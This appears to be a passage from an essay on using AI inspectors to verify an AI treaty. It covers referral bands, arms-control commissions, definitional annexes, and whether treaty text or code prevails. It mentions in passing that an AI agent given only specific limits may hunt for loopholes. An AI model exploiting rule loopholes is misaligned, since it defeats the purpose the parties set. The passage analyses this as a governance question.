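| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 499 |

The narrowest band prevents about 44 wrong verdicts but requires 136 referrals, or roughly three for each mistake avoided. Widening the band to 1 requires ten further referrals per mistake avoided, and widening it to 1.5 requires 40. About 122 of the first 136 referrals concern lawful cases, so the parties would spend most of their time on innocent activity. Referrals also reveal a little more about the inspected party, because a verdict with three possible outcomes can carry up to 1.6 bits instead of one.

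The band works only if the score reflects the inspector's uncertainty. An inspector that assigns high confidence to one of several defensible meanings of "offensive" will never refer the question. The label should also distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the rule. The inspector could return "insufficient evidence" when logs are missing, and "rule unclear" when the evidence establishes what a laboratory did but the clause supports two answers.

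An "undetermined" verdict may also be less neutral than it sounds. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council merely because it cannot verify the state's compliance, though in practice it seems to do so only when there is fairly clear evidence of serious violations. An AI treaty would need to specify whether a state may continue an activity while the verdict on it is undetermined. Otherwise, the other parties will decide that for themselves.

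Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in roughly increasing order of severity:

1. The verifier asks the inspected party for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more intensively.
3. It uses more intrusive methods, such as letting the tests output more information or letting people read the party's declarations.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.
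5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that nobody can build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

This sequence works when the doubt is about facts. If the parties disagree about what "offensive" means, inspecting the laboratory more closely won't help, and a partial penalty would punish a state for a reading that the treaty permits. The request for clarification is the only step that can help then, and only if it leads to talks about the rule.

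The parties can also reduce doubtful cases by changing what they allow. Baker describes how START I required different types of missile to have distinguishing features, so that people could tell them apart during inspections and in satellite images. Under the invented ban on training AI "for offensive cyber operations", the parties could require security companies to train break-in tools only at registered sites, for named clients. That would make lawful work easier to recognise, but the companies would have to pay the extra expense and disclose their clients.

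### Questions for a standing commission

Baker and colleagues cite the consultative commissions of arms control treaties as useful places to clear up ambiguities. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, and START I and New START each had their own commission. Diplomats and technical experts from both sides met there in private.

One question the parties settled was what the ABM Treaty meant by testing "in an ABM mode". The treaty forbade testing anti-aircraft weapons in this way, to stop either side from turning them into missile defences, but it did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed that a radar of the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. The Soviet Union might have been upgrading the system, or using the radar to collect data on its own missile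 tests, which the treaty allowed.

The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1975. The Soviet delegates denied any breach, and the radar activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the commission completed an agreed statement on the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode" and on the use of air-defence radars at test ranges. It added an understanding in 1985 about operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time.

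The commission quickly removed the immediate cause of suspicion, but took about three years to agree on the meaning of one phrase and another seven to refine it. Privacy helped the two governments agree because neither had to concede a point in public, though it also kept outsiders from checking the agreement.

A commission can do nothing if one side stays away. Russia called off a New START commission session planned for Cairo in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

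### Writing more of the answer into the treaty

The parties can settle some questions of meaning before those questions come up in an inspection. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several drafting tools for doing this, which would also work for an inspector.

Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention lets the parties give a term a special meaning. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest doing this for terms with no settled public definition, such as an AI system's "self-replication". For the invented clause, the parties could define an offensive cyber operation as entering a computer without permission from its owner or from the state where it is located. Police who shut down a criminal gang's server with the host state's consent would clearly be within the law. But the definition raises new questions, such as whose permission counts when the gang's data are spread over servers in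 four countries. The parties could add definitions later.

*Treaty-Following AI* mentions a rule under which "subsequent practice" would refer mainly to the practice of other AI agents. This might make the agents more consistent, but it would move authority over the treaty's meaning from governments to the agents.

An annex of decided cases would show how the parties apply their definitions. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful, because they show where a violation begins. In one case, a company might train a model to break into a client's network with the client's consent. In the other, the consent expired a week before the training began. As with the test cases for programs, every new version of the inspector would have to give the agreed answers. Some of those answers could be "refer to the parties", which would let the negotiators record a disagreement without resolving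 it.

The annex would need updating, and the test ban treaty has a simple procedure for technical changes to its screening list. A change counts as approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which no party votes against it. The simple procedure would be wrong for many new test cases, because adding an example that determines what counts as "offensive" is hardly a technical change.

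A statement of purpose helps with cases that the annex doesn't cover. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a text containing only specific limits invites an AI agent to look for loopholes. If the purpose is clear, an interpreter can choose the reading that lets the treaty work. But a grand purpose such as "preventing harm from AI" could expand every ban in the treaty, particularly if a model already tends to read rules broadly. So the drafters should also state what they want to protect, such as defensive research.

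Maas and Olasunkanmi also propose a standing tribunal whose rulings AI agents would have to follow. It could decide actual disputes and build up precedents by ruling on hypothetical cases before anyone faces an accusation. It could also decide against a state that refuses to compromise, which a two-party commission could not do. But its rulings, like those of the WTO's Appellate Body, could drift from what the parties intended.

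The tribunal's capacity is another limit. If an inspector referred 60 open questions a year and the tribunal decided 12, the backlog would reach 240 after five years. The tribunal could avoid this if many of the referrals raised the same question, because one ruling would then settle all of them.

### Whether text or code prevails

If the parties attach a program to the treaty, someone will eventually find a case in which the program and the text disagree. The same problem arises when a treaty is written in several languages. The test ban treaty has equally authentic texts in six languages, but parties to a treaty may instead specify that one language prevails. A treaty could similarly specify whether its text or its program prevails.

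When the text takes priority over the program, a state flagged for a violation can argue that the encoding is wrong, and the parties can correct it without amending their obligations. This leaves companies uncertain, because one that passes the official test may still be in breach. The parties could reduce this uncertainty by protecting anyone who relies in good faith on an official result before a correction is announced. The protection should not cover people who knew about a flaw in the program, because they could otherwise keep quiet and exploit it until it was corrected.

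The parties could instead make the code the authentic text. Everyone could then run the rule in advance and get the same answer as the inspector. But the rule and its encoding would be the same thing, so there would be no legal basis for calling a result an encoding error. If the parties to the collision rules at sea had adopted the 2021 formulas as authentic, the reversed inequality in the published version would have been the law.

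The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and its terms gave the code priority over any description in words. That June, someone used a flaw in the code to divert about $50 million worth of the fund's currency. The fund's terms arguably allowed this. In July, most Ethereum users adopted new software that returned the money.

James Grimmelmann argued in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that a program's meaning depends on people's continuing agreement about how to run it, so code cannot replace that agreement. Mireille Hildebrandt objected in *Code-driven Law* (2020) that code fixes how a rule will apply before the cases arise, while written law leaves room to contest its application. Both objections are strong for treaties, because the members of parliament who approve a treaty need to understand it. They could not do so if the code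 were a language model, because nobody can read its billions of numbers as a rule.

### When referral or detail defeats the purpose

Referring cases to the parties can prevent enforcement. In the example of 1,000 cases, an inspector limited to two verdicts clears 7 of the 100 breaches. With a band of *w* = 1, the inspector clears only one breach but refers another 30 to the parties. If the accused state can block every decision on these referrals, about 31 breaches go unpunished. States would also learn what an undetermined case looks like and design their projects to resemble one.

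Much depends on what happens if the parties fail to decide. The test ban treaty uses different defaults for starting and continuing an on-site inspection. An inspection can't begin unless at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it. Once it has begun and the inspectors have sent a progress report, it continues unless a majority votes within 72 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could pause a disputed project for 60 days and let it resume unless the parties or a tribunal had found a breach. The accused state would gain nothing by delaying during the pause, but its rivals could raise false doubts to slow its research. The test ban treaty discourages frivolous inspection requests by allowing the council to charge the requesting state for the preparations.

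Detailed annexes may be impossible to negotiate. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that negotiators may lack time, that some governments have too few diplomats, and that states sometimes agree only on superficial ideas. Longer texts can also create new contradictions. A treaty with 20 provisions has 190 pairs of provisions that might conflict, and one with 200 has 19,900. AI could help drafters find these contradictions, but it can't make governments agree on their goals.

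The hardest objection to answer is that these tools expose disagreements a vague word would have hidden. Governments that can all sign a ban on "offensive" operations might abandon the talks if they first had to decide 100 test cases. Negotiators therefore sometimes have good reason to leave difficult cases out of the annex.

If a treaty leaves a term open, an AI inspector that checks hundreds of sites every month could run into a disputed case within weeks, and by then a particular government would stand accused. Negotiators who want to keep the term open could instruct the inspector to report nothing about an agreed class of disputed cases. Violations in that class would go unreported, but every party would know about the gap when it signed.
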